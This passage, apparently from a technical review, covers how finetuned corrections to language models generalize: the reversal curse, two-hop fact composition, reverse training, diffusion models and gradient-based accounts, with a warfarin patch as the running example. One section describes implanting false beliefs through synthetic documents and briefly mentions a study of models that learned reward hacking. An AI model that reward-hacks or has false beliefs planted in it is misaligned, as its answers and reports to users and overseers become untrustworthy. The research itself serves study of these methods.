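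This extension requires caution. The pairs in the experiment were arbitrary, so a model that missed the instruction had no other way to arrive at *Charlotte's Web*. With warfarin, a model has read a great deal about bleeding risks and may reach the right answer without the new rule. The score above 80% is also weaker evidence than it seems. In those instructions the answer came shortly after the question, as it did in the test, so a model could score well by continuing familiar text, without treating the sentence as an instruction.

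### Producing an answer and recognizing it

Results also depend on the question format. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and multiple choice. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, and the other five models followed the same pattern. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which have four options, would score 25%.

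| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

A model that had learned a fact with the name before the description could rarely produce the name from the description, but it could usually pick the name from a list. The result in the last row is stranger, because the model could answer the open question but did little better than guessing when the right answer was among the options.

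Lin and colleagues looked for the reason by asking four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models usually began that fact with a name, even when they had learned it with the description first. When asked to match the description of the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" with a name, one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, had composed the work, although its training text named Uriah Hawthorne. Starting from names works if the model has learned to get from a name to a description, but it leads to wrong answers if the model has learned only the opposite direction.

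This distinction affects the warfarin patch. The reversed question in the running example, "I take ibuprofen every day and start warfarin tomorrow", mentions both drugs, so the model only has to recognize a bad combination. "What should I avoid while I'm taking ibuprofen?" is harder because the model has to supply warfarin. The reversal curse applies much more directly to this second question. A developer who tests only the first could easily miss the problem, and one who uses a multiple-choice test could miss it too.

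### Word order or missing logic?

A model that has read "A is the father of B" might fail on a related question because it never learned how "father" and "son" are connected, or it might know the connection but be unable to retrieve A when the question starts from B. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, distinguished between these possibilities by training small models from scratch on text about invented families. The text stated each relationship in both directions for most families, but in only one direction for the test families, such as "A is the father of B".

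Suppose the training text says "A is the father of B." Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know the inverse relation, but keeps A before B. The text directly answers "Who is the father of B?", but this question reverses the order. With suitable training, the models scored above 95% on the first kind of question but peaked at around 50% on the second.

The gap between the two orders was about as large for friends as for fathers and sons, even though friendship is mutual and so has no separate inverse relation to learn. People's jobs, by contrast, appeared in the training text in both orders, and the models answered questions in both orders almost equally well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models understand the relations and that the order of the text causes the failures.

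Learning to infer inverse relations took a lot of data. The researchers continued training the pretrained GPT-2 small on the invented families, then asked it to complete statements about people it had never seen, with the original fact in the prompt. Its score on inverse relations rose from 6% to 38% after 30,000 families and to 99% after 50,000. A two-step rule, that a father's father is a grandfather, was even harder to learn. A model trained from scratch scored near zero on it after 50,000 families and 47.6% after 100,000.

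The experiment is cleaner than anything possible with a commercial model, but the models were small and their text came from a few templates. The researchers also didn't test the pretrained GPT-2 for reversal failures. But their explanation agrees with proofs that, in very simple models, left-to-right training strengthens only one direction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation.

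### Reversing the training text

If order is the cause, an obvious remedy is to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once mechanically reversed, without working out what each sentence implies. "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would also appear as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". The model still processes text from left to right, and handles the backward text much like a second language.

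One version keeps names intact, as in this example. Another cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the segments, but keeps the word order within each segment. The researchers finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the invented celebrities and tested it in the untrained direction.

| Finetuning method | Trained name first, asked for the name | Trained description first, asked for the description |
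|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Scores in the trained direction hardly changed. The size of the segments matters because the model has to produce the answer in normal word order. A method that preserves word order only within names teaches the model to produce descriptions backward.

Reverse training can also fail when a question gives too few details. In a test with biographies of 100,000 invented people, a model given reverse training that kept names intact could name 99.0% of them from six details, but none from the date of birth alone. In the reversed biographies the name came after all the other details, so the model had learned to produce it from the whole set. A model trained on long documents that a developer has reversed may also fail when a user mentions only one of the relevant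 facts.

Reverse training produced much smaller gains when used during a model's original training. Golovneva and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name celebrities given their parents' names. With the same amount of computation, reverse training raised the success rate within ten attempts from 3.9% to 10.4%. The average score on nine standard benchmarks fell from 49.4 to 47.6, though the reverse-trained model was trained on only half as much distinct text.

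Reverse training itself supplies the missing direction, so its gain, like ChainEdit's, is not strictly carry-over. Berglund and colleagues had shown models 30 other facts in both orders, but this did not help with the facts shown in only one order.

### Masking and diffusion

Some training methods hide parts of a text and make the model fill them in, so it can learn to predict an earlier word from a later one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested two such methods on facts shown only in the forward order. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, correctly named 86.4% of the invented celebrities from their descriptions. Gemma-3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model, reached 45.0% when trained on each sentence preceded by a copy with some words hidden, and scored close to zero with standard training.

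They then repeated the training without ever hiding the name, so the model still learned to fill in the description and the words between, but never to predict the name from the rest of the sentence. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% for both methods, on the celebrities and on two other datasets. A model apparently has to be trained to predict the particular item it will later need to recall. Even then, measurements of its internal states suggest that it stores the two directions separately.

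This result suggests a weakness in the warfarin patch. Warfarin appears in the question, so the patch doesn't train the model to produce the word "warfarin" from a mention of ibuprofen. If the model can do so after the patch, it probably learned this from medical text in its earlier training data. Adding a few examples with warfarin in the answer would be a simple precaution.

Diffusion language models, which are trained in a related way, produce text by filling in hidden words over several passes. Many researchers expected them to escape the reversal curse, but the evidence is mixed. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trained tiny one-layer models on pairs of symbols in one order. The diffusion models answered 34% to 56% of the reversed queries, while comparable left-to-right models answered none. On sequences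 of ten tokens, changing only how the model represented word positions moved the reverse score between 11.5% and 99.8%.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, got less encouraging results from LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. After training on statements like "A's parent is B", the model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.7% of the time, and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9% of the time. But it also scored 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the original direction and changes only the wording, so some of the apparent reversal failure may be a failure to handle new phrasing. Their remedy, which hides whole names at once and adds some reversed examples, raised each of the three low scores by less than four points.

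Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between the two directions in a diffusion model trained on their invented families. The results may differ because the last stage of He and colleagues' training hid only the answers, so that stage did not train their model to predict the names in the questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also concludes from recent work that reading in both directions does not eliminate reversal failures.

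### Reversal in recent models

The gap has become small on well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether each model could complete a fact when given the original passage leading up to it. For facts that passed this check, GPT-5 without reasoning answered 82.9% of questions correctly in the original order and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse on open questions, but none did clearly worse in reverse on multiple choice.

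However, these facts are a poor guide to what happens after a patch, because the web may state a fact from Wikipedia many times and in both orders, whereas a patch may state it in only one. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* describes finetuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities, which is closer to a patch. Without reasoning, the model failed to produce names from descriptions even with 16 attempts.

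The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train the model to reason about what it had learned. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it listed one celebrity after another, recalled what each was known for, and moved on if the description didn't match. This avoids the reversal because each check runs from name to description, the direction the model had learned. Accuracy rose well above zero but stayed much lower than when the facts were in the prompt. The model sometimes misjudged a match, and it could only check names it produced. The researchers had to train it to produce random names from the list of 120 to make this possible. Guessing and checking might work for common painkillers, since there are only a handful, but it is less promising for a safety rule that applies to situations nobody has listed.

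## Finetuning experiments on combining facts

A model can learn a fact in the right direction and still fail to combine it with another fact, as edited models did on MQuAKE. MQuAKE's questions were about real people and places, so shortcuts in the training text may have affected the scores. Researchers can rule out such shortcuts by inventing the facts.

### Spouses and birth cities

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Answering a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", requires combining these two facts.

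The training data stated the two facts of each set in separate question-answer pairs, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 sets, it also included the two-hop question, answered once with only the city and once with the spouse followed by the city. These demonstrations were meant to teach the models the general skill of combining facts. The test used the two-hop questions from the other 243 sets, which had no demonstrations.

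The researchers finetuned four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and answered most test questions correctly when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers also measured the probability of the correct city in the two open models. As with the reversal curse, the correct answer was about as probable as a wrong one, in this case a city from another test question.

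The good chain-of-thought results also depended partly on the demonstrations. When the researchers removed the demonstrations with written-out reasoning from Llama's training data, the model still recalled the single facts but became much worse at combining them with chain of thought. A patch made from one corrected answer has no demonstrations like these, so it may benefit less from chain of thought than these models did.

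### Two attempts to force the missing step

To answer immediately, a model must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer and the spouse's birthplace in a later one. Training might store the two facts in the wrong order. This could not explain the whole failure, because facts scattered at random across the layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training only Llama's early layers on the marriages, only later layers on the birthplaces, and all layers on the two-hop demonstrations. The correct answers became slightly more probable but stayed close to chance.

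The other attempt rewarded the model for identifying the spouse internally. The researchers changed the quantity that training minimizes to

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the usual language-modeling loss, and c is a small constant. L_aux measures how poorly the vector at the end of the phrase describing the spouse, taken from the tenth of 32 layers, matches the spouse's name. One version trained this vector to predict the name, and the other trained it to resemble the vector that represents the name as input.

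Neither version helped. L_aux reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions, so the model had apparently memorized the right vectors without learning to look up a spouse. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether identifying the spouse would have been enough.

### Conditions under which models combined facts

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts always appeared in the same training document. Adding details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten brought it back to chance. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a direct association between Russ and Showing, because one follows the other in the text. If so, it gave the right answer without combining the facts. Such an association would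 still be useful for a patch. For example, a training document could say that patients with mechanical heart valves take warfarin and then that they should avoid ibuprofen.

Llama also beat chance without any finetuning when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

The most informative exception combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama the favorite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created a given person's favorite language. Across 17 datasets of this kind, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. This is well below its 65% recall of the real facts, but the model could not have memorized the answers, because the people did not exist. The researchers were surprised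 and could not explain why one real fact made such a difference.

Larger models may do better. On questions about real people and places, commercial models were also more accurate with chain of thought than without it, though the gap may shrink as models grow. These results are harder to interpret because the training data may contain the answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests the ability to combine facts develops late. Its eight-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, reached only about 50% accuracy on a very simple two-hop question about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

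### Saying a name and looking it up

Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem is how the model represents the connecting name. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from "Hay" as an input. The internal vector that makes the model output "Hay" may not help it look up a fact about Hay. Chain of thought would solve this, because a name the model has written becomes part of its input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites related evidence from earlier studies, in which models often found the connecting name but did not use it in later layers.

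Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a design that avoids the mismatch. Their models process the text twice and pass the connecting name to the second round as an input token. The test questions used connecting names that had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Standard transformers answered almost none of them, while two of the three new designs answered almost all. This worked only when the models trained on the answers alone. When they trained on every token, as language models normally do, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the models could still recall both facts.

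Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reports that ordinary models can combine newly taught facts. Shi argues that standard finetuning teaches the model to output a word, while the next reasoning step needs something the model can look up. A new training method, LEGIBLE, changes how the fact enters the weights and uses no multi-hop examples. Models trained this way combined the new facts more often than facts they had learned before. The method also worked on Balesni and colleagues' test, so their result seems to reflect a weakness of standard finetuning more than an inability to reason.

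### Training on inferred consequences

A developer can also work out the consequences of a new fact before training and include them in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model infer these consequences, since models usually infer more from facts in their prompt than from facts they were finetuned on.

They first compared finetuning a model on the training data with putting the same data in its prompt. Three of their four main datasets used nonsense words so that the model could not have learned the answers beforehand. The fourth used the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's results with each method.

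| Dataset | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each used in 10 examples | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? | Prompt somewhat better |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How are troff and yomp related? | Finetuning above chance, prompt much better |
| Celebrities | 3,600 examples | Which name fits this description? | Finetuning near zero, prompt close to perfect |
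| Hierarchy of 110 categories | 2,200 short articles | Reversals, syllogisms and categories with only one known fact | Prompt better overall, but barely better on categories with one known fact |

The model only had to choose among four names, so its score near zero on the celebrities is worse than guessing. The finetuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce during training, regardless of the description. A patch could similarly make the model favor the patched answer in unrelated cases.

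On the hierarchy dataset, finetuning alone did better than chance on reversals. The dataset copies the structure of real categories, so several facts can support the same conclusion. A model that has read that birds include eagles may have trouble concluding that eagles are birds, but reading elsewhere that eagles have wings makes that easier to guess. Medical knowledge has the same kind of structure, which is some reason to expect finetuning to generalize better on facts about warfarin than on facts about invented celebrities.

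In the hardest test, the only fact the training data gave about some categories was which larger category they belong to. For example, if "gruds" are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, then gruds are warm-blooded. The model did poorly on these inferences whether it learned the facts from finetuning or from the prompt. This test resembles a patch that introduces a rule no other training text supports.

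To improve finetuning, the researchers prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set and asked for everything that followed from one document in light of the rest. Finetuning on the original data together with these inferences improved results on all four datasets, and in many cases the finetuned model did better than the model with the data in its prompt. Splitting the documents into separate sentences also helped. When a document states the same fact several times, the earlier versions make the later ones easy to predict, so the model may learn little from the repetition.

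As with ChainEdit and reverse training, the method's gains are not strictly carry-over. Its advantage is that nobody has to write rules or search a database, but any wrong inference the model makes also ends up in the training data. The evidence comes from two sizes of one model, and the smaller one sometimes learned less from its prompt than from ordinary finetuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words lowered the scores considerably, so such words may have made the prompt look less useful than it is.

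For the warfarin patch, a developer could give a model the NHS's rule, a list of brand names and the reasons doctors prescribe warfarin, then ask it to write out the consequences. Giving it only the corrected answer about ibuprofen would be riskier, because the model would first have to infer the rule.

### Facts taught through many documents

The most encouraging results come from *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on thousands of generated texts that treat a fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 texts of many types, such as news articles and textbook passages, which the researchers mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the texts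 for one fact cost about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one.

Slocum and colleagues used three tests to see whether a model would apply a fact beyond direct questions:

- A practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- A question about a consequence, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures.
- A rough estimate, such as how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

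Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one. In all three tests, the trained models usually applied the false facts, except for the most absurd facts. The editing method AlphaEdit did poorly on the same tests. A carefully chosen prompt worked about as well as training on the documents, but models given a false fact in the prompt often abandoned it when challenged.

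Variety mattered more than repetition for this wider use. When the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of wider use. Developers often try to strengthen a patch by adding more wordings of the same example. If they then tested only direct questions, they would not notice what the model had failed to learn.

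These results don't contradict those on Russ and Hay. Most of the tests required a model to combine one new fact with things it already knew, which is where Llama had some success. The model could also write out its reasoning. And some of its success may not be carry-over, because the documents came from a description that included likely implications of the fact.

The method has several limits:

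- It takes a lot of text. The models usually began to adopt a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.
- Facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text.
- The training can cause over-reach. One model had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio and brought it up when asked about choosing a career in health policy. Mixing in web pages and starting each training document with a fixed marker reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them.
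- Labels may not prevent a model from learning an error. When the researchers put a notice on every document saying that its contents were false, the models still adopted the more plausible claims. Training text that repeats an old mistake in order to correct it might therefore reinforce the mistake.

All 24 facts were also false, whereas most patches teach something true, which should be easier to reconcile with what the model already knows. On the other hand, the study didn't test norms, which developers also try to teach with synthetic documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason for caution about norms. It used about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as helpful for AI safety. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to reward-hack from starting to misbehave in other ways,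 but they did not.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, so that the model would accept any new fact placed in that tag. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the model used the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model used the facts more often than 9% of the time, but it usually cited the prompt when it did, which would be acceptable in a safety patch. The trained model was less likely to stick to a fact under pressure than models trained on documents about that fact alone.

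Sutradhar and Roger report a small result in which adding short question-and-answer examples to the training data did not make the model use the facts in practical tasks. They attribute this to the lack of reasoning in the examples. The warfarin patch is also a short question-and-answer example without reasoning.

### Is it enough to supply the fact?

Putting a correction in the prompt avoids having to store it in the model, but the model still has to use it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested this on 1,500 problems that require about four or five facts each. The problems are split equally among questions about people and places, programming tasks and mathematics problems. The researchers first asked each model about the individual facts, then supplied only the ones it was missing, either in the prompt or through finetuning.

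The table shows the results on people and places. A response counted as a success only if its final answer was right and its reasoning agreed with every required fact.

| Model | No facts supplied | Facts in the prompt | Finetuned on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | – |

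Finetuning on the facts made almost no difference, but this score can't show whether the models failed to learn the facts or learned them and didn't use them. The prompt helped Qwen and GPT greatly but not Llama, so a developer can't assume that a correction in the prompt will work equally well in every model.

The benefit also depended on how much else was in the prompt. When the researchers supplied the missing facts for all 500 questions at once, Qwen-3 1.7B's score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%. A long list of corrections may therefore be practical for some models but not others.

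Supplying facts helped much less with programming, partly because the models already had more of the required facts. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose only from 35.9% to 36.8%. With the missing facts in its prompt, the reasoning model o4-mini used all the required functions correctly in 77.0% of tasks, but it did so and produced a working program in only 40.6% of tasks.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On people and places, o4-mini scored 79.6%, higher than GPT-4.1-mini. But when Qwen-3 1.7B reasoned at length, its score fell from 83.6% to 6.4%. Its final answers were still right 51.2% of the time, so the strict scoring of its reasoning explains only part of the drop.

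### The patient with a mechanical heart valve

In the two-step warfarin case, a user on a blood thinner for a mechanical heart valve asks what to take for a headache. The model probably learned the connection between the valve and warfarin from medical text in its original training data. Only the advice is new, so this case is more like the one about favorite programming languages than the one about Russ and Hay.

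Still, the 20% success rate from that experiment doesn't predict the rate for warfarin. The model had to recall the new fact before the old one in that experiment, but the warfarin question requires the opposite order. The model may also have read that people on any blood thinner should avoid ibuprofen, which would let it answer correctly without the patch. A correct answer is therefore evidence of carry-over only if the unpatched model gets the question wrong.

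Chain of thought should help if the model writes "a mechanical valve, so probably warfarin." The word "warfarin" is then in its input, as it was in the patched question, and only one step remains. But the headache question has no direct cue to identify the user's blood thinner, unlike "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", where the wording is a strong cue to find the spouse first. A model could reason at length about the causes of headaches and the right dose of ibuprofen without reaching the fact that the patch corrected.

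The developer could supply that reason by also training or instructing the assistant to identify a user's current medicines before suggesting another. This more general habit would make the assistant more likely to think of warfarin here. It would also help the agent handling the pharmacy order, which has to check the patient's record before it ships the ibuprofen.

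## Mathematical accounts of why an update stays local

Finetuning on the corrected warfarin answer changes weights that the model also uses for every other question. Calculus can approximate how a single small training step affects its answer to any of them.

### One training step

Let x be the patched question and y its corrected answer. The gradient g = ∇ log p(y | x; θ) lists, for each weight, how quickly the log-probability of y rises as that weight increases. A training step of size η changes the weights to

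θ′ = θ + ηg

Now take another question x′ with the right answer y′ and its own gradient g′. The step moves each weight by η times its entry in g, and the log-probability of y′ responds at the rate given by the matching entry in g′. Adding this up over all the weights gives

log p(y′ | x′; θ′) − log p(y′ | x′; θ) ≈ η⟨g′, g⟩

The inner product ⟨g′, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If it is positive, the step makes y′ more probable, and if it is zero, the step leaves y′ about as probable as before. The error is of order η², so it is negligible for a small enough step.

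This formula has no term for whether y′ follows from y. An entailed case benefits only if its answer depends on the same weights in a similar way. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the effect is also symmetric, meaning that a step on x changes x′ as much as a step on x′ changes x, up to the same small error. Entailment, however, often runs in only one direction. For example, a rule against taking any NSAID with warfarin entails the rule about ibuprofen, but not the reverse.

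*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applies a more detailed version of this formula to language models. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives this version as a product of three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction on the trained example and the target. The second measures how similar the model's gradients are on the trained example and on another example. The third adjusts for what the model already predicts on that other example.

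The gap shrinks as the model learns the right token, from 0.5 when the model gives that token a probability of 50% to 0.01 at 99%. Once the model answers the patched question well, more training on it barely affects any other case, including entailed cases that the model still gets wrong.

The formula also predicts that an update can spread too far. In an example from the thesis, a network that recognizes handwritten digits takes one training step on a 4. The step makes the network more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, and has almost no effect on how it reads a 0. The update spreads the trained answer to similar inputs, whether or not that answer is right for them. A healthy adult's question about ibuprofen resembles the patched question, so the warning could spread to that question too.

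### A small linear memory

A *linear memory* is a matrix W that converts the vector for a question into a score for each possible answer. It is a crude model of a transformer layer, but *TANSAR* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the weight matrices of trained transformers act as linear memories.

Take the invented couple Russ and Hay, and Hay's birthplace, Showing. Each of the three has a vector of length 1, at right angles to the other two. The question "Who is Russ's spouse?" has a vector x, also of length 1. The score of an answer with vector e is eᵀWx. If h is Hay's vector, a gradient step that raises Hay's score is

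W′ = W + ηhxᵀ

The added term, hxᵀ, is an *outer product*, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of h and an entry of x. (ROME's edit has the same form.) For another question x′, the score of an answer e changes by

η(e · h)(x · x′)

The answer has to overlap with Hay, and the question has to overlap with the trained question. The table gives the results for four questions, using illustrative overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5.

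| Question | Overlap with trained question | Right answer | Gain for right answer | Gain for Hay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ's spouse? | 1 | Hay | η | η |
| Who is Russ married to? | 0.8 | Hay | 0.8η | 0.8η |
| Who is Hay's spouse? | 0 | Russ | 0 | 0 |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? | 0.5 | Showing | 0 | 0.5η |

The reversed question gains nothing because it is about a different person and its vector is at right angles to x. Even if the two vectors overlapped, it wouldn't help, because the gain would go to Hay rather than Russ.

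The overlap between the two-hop question and the trained one raises the score of the wrong answer. Because the probabilities of all the answers sum to one, Showing becomes slightly less likely. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same error in real models. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's nationality to Syrian, the models answered "Syria" when asked for his language.

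Storing Hay's birthplace adds another outer product, but the sum of the two still doesn't connect Russ to Showing. To connect them, the model has to read the memory twice, either through chain of thought or internally if its design allows. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) compares small models with and without a shared memory that later steps can read again. Edits to the shared memory carried over strongly to two-hop questions. Without it, running the same layers repeatedly helped only partly.

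More training on the same question does not change these proportions. The total change to W always has the form uxᵀ for some vector u, so every other question receives a share of the change in score equal to its overlap with x. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and training raises the probability of the right one from 5% to 95%. A rewording that also started at 5% reaches 85% if its overlap is 0.8, but only 36% if its overlap is 0.4. A model that always gives its most probable answer would still get the second rewording wrong, so a test that counts only right and wrong answers would show no carry-over to it, even though it received 40% of the change in score.

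### Proofs for left-to-right models

The linear memory fails on reversals partly because its vectors are exactly at right angles. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a similar result without this assumption. In their simplest model, each token has a random vector, and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is the matrix of trained weights. The training data contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. They proved that, at every point in training,

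L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the missing reversal. The constant ε can be arbitrarily small if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, reducing the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reversal loss at 93% or more of its starting value. Training on the other pairs gives the model no useful information about this one. The result also applies to finetuning from weights that already handle reversals of other pairs, as long as the model starts with no strong preference about the new pair.

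If each token has its own coordinate, the score of token j after token i is a single entry, Θᵢⱼ, and the score for the reverse order is a separate entry, Θⱼᵢ. Training on i followed by j therefore raises Θᵢⱼ without changing Θⱼᵢ.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences made up of a name, a relation and another name. All its weights start at zero. The probability of the right answer in the trained direction approaches 1, while in reverse it never exceeds 1/M, which is no better than guessing among the M tokens in the vocabulary. A related theorem on two-hop questions shows that a model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" in separate sentences also does no better than guessing when going directly from A to C. The proof does not apply if one training sequence contains both facts, which fits the better results that Balesni and colleagues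 got when both facts were in the same document.

The researchers also trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. It learned its training data almost perfectly, but the missing reversals of those 60 pairs did not become more probable, and the weights for them stayed close to zero.

A training objective that always strengthened both directions would also teach the model to write "tall is John" when trained on "John is tall". Whether a reversal is valid depends on the relation, which a symmetric objective does not account for.

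### The Identity Bridge theorem

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* reaches the same negative result in a different way, then shows that a small change to the training data can reverse it. The change is to add examples that contain only identity statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice."

The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer trained on N pairs, such as wives and husbands, where N is at least 2. For one pair, Alice and Bob, the weights that matter form a small table:

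| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Output: Alice** | f | g |
| **Output: Bob** | l | m |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" changes the l-type weights, but answering "Who is Bob's wife?" requires the g-type weights. By the theorem, training on forward facts alone leaves all the g-type weights at zero, so the model scores every possible wife equally. If the training data also includes identity examples, the correct wife scores higher than every other name.

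The proof relies on a known tendency of gradient descent. The model stores its table as the product of two matrices, and long training then favors tables with a small *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For a single pair, leaving out the weights that all pairs share, the nuclear norm is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

The forward fact requires l to be at least 1. With l = 1 and f = m = 0, the norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest at g = 0. Adding identity examples requires f and m to be at least 1 too. With f = l = m = 1, the norm is 2.24 at g = 0 and falls to a minimum of 2 at g = 1. The minimum-norm solution therefore now includes the missing reverse weight, g, although no training example requires it.

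The result depends on storing the table as a product of matrices. The transformer that Zhu, Huang and colleagues analyzed uses a single matrix, for which gradient descent favors a small sum of squared weights. Setting g = 0 minimizes that sum with or without identity examples.

The theorem needs several other assumptions:

- Each name has its own coordinate, so no two names overlap at the start.
- The attention weights are fixed, and the model pays equal attention to the name and the relation.
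- The vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband".
- Each name has exactly one partner.
- Training gets the loss low enough and then runs to its limit, and the minimization problem has a single solution.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption about opposite vectors, because that assumption supplies the knowledge that the two relations are inverses. The researchers justify it as an idealization of what a model learns in its original training.

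The remedy worked only partly. The researchers finetuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. Accuracy on reversed questions was 0% with forward facts alone and about 50% with the best version of the identity examples. The plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a single token but 10% when it was three tokens long. It also varied from 12% to 55% with the strength of *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Some of the errors came from a shortcut: the model copied the name in the question and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

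This gain is better evidence of carry-over than a gain from reverse training, because the identity examples never state who Bob's wife is. But the method is hard to apply to the warfarin patch. Warfarin interacts with many drugs, and ibuprofen is not the only one to avoid, so "the drug to avoid with the drug to avoid with warfarin" doesn't identify one drug the way "the wife of Alice's husband" identifies one person.

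### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden words. When training on "A is B", such a model may be given "[hidden] is B" and have to predict A. This trains it to predict A from B, but only when A comes first in the sentence. In the reversed question, "B is [hidden]", A comes last. Jeon and colleagues asked why training on one word order should help with the other.

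In their one-layer model, a visible token B at position j adds this amount to the score of A at the hidden position i:

αᵢⱼ · Y(A, B)

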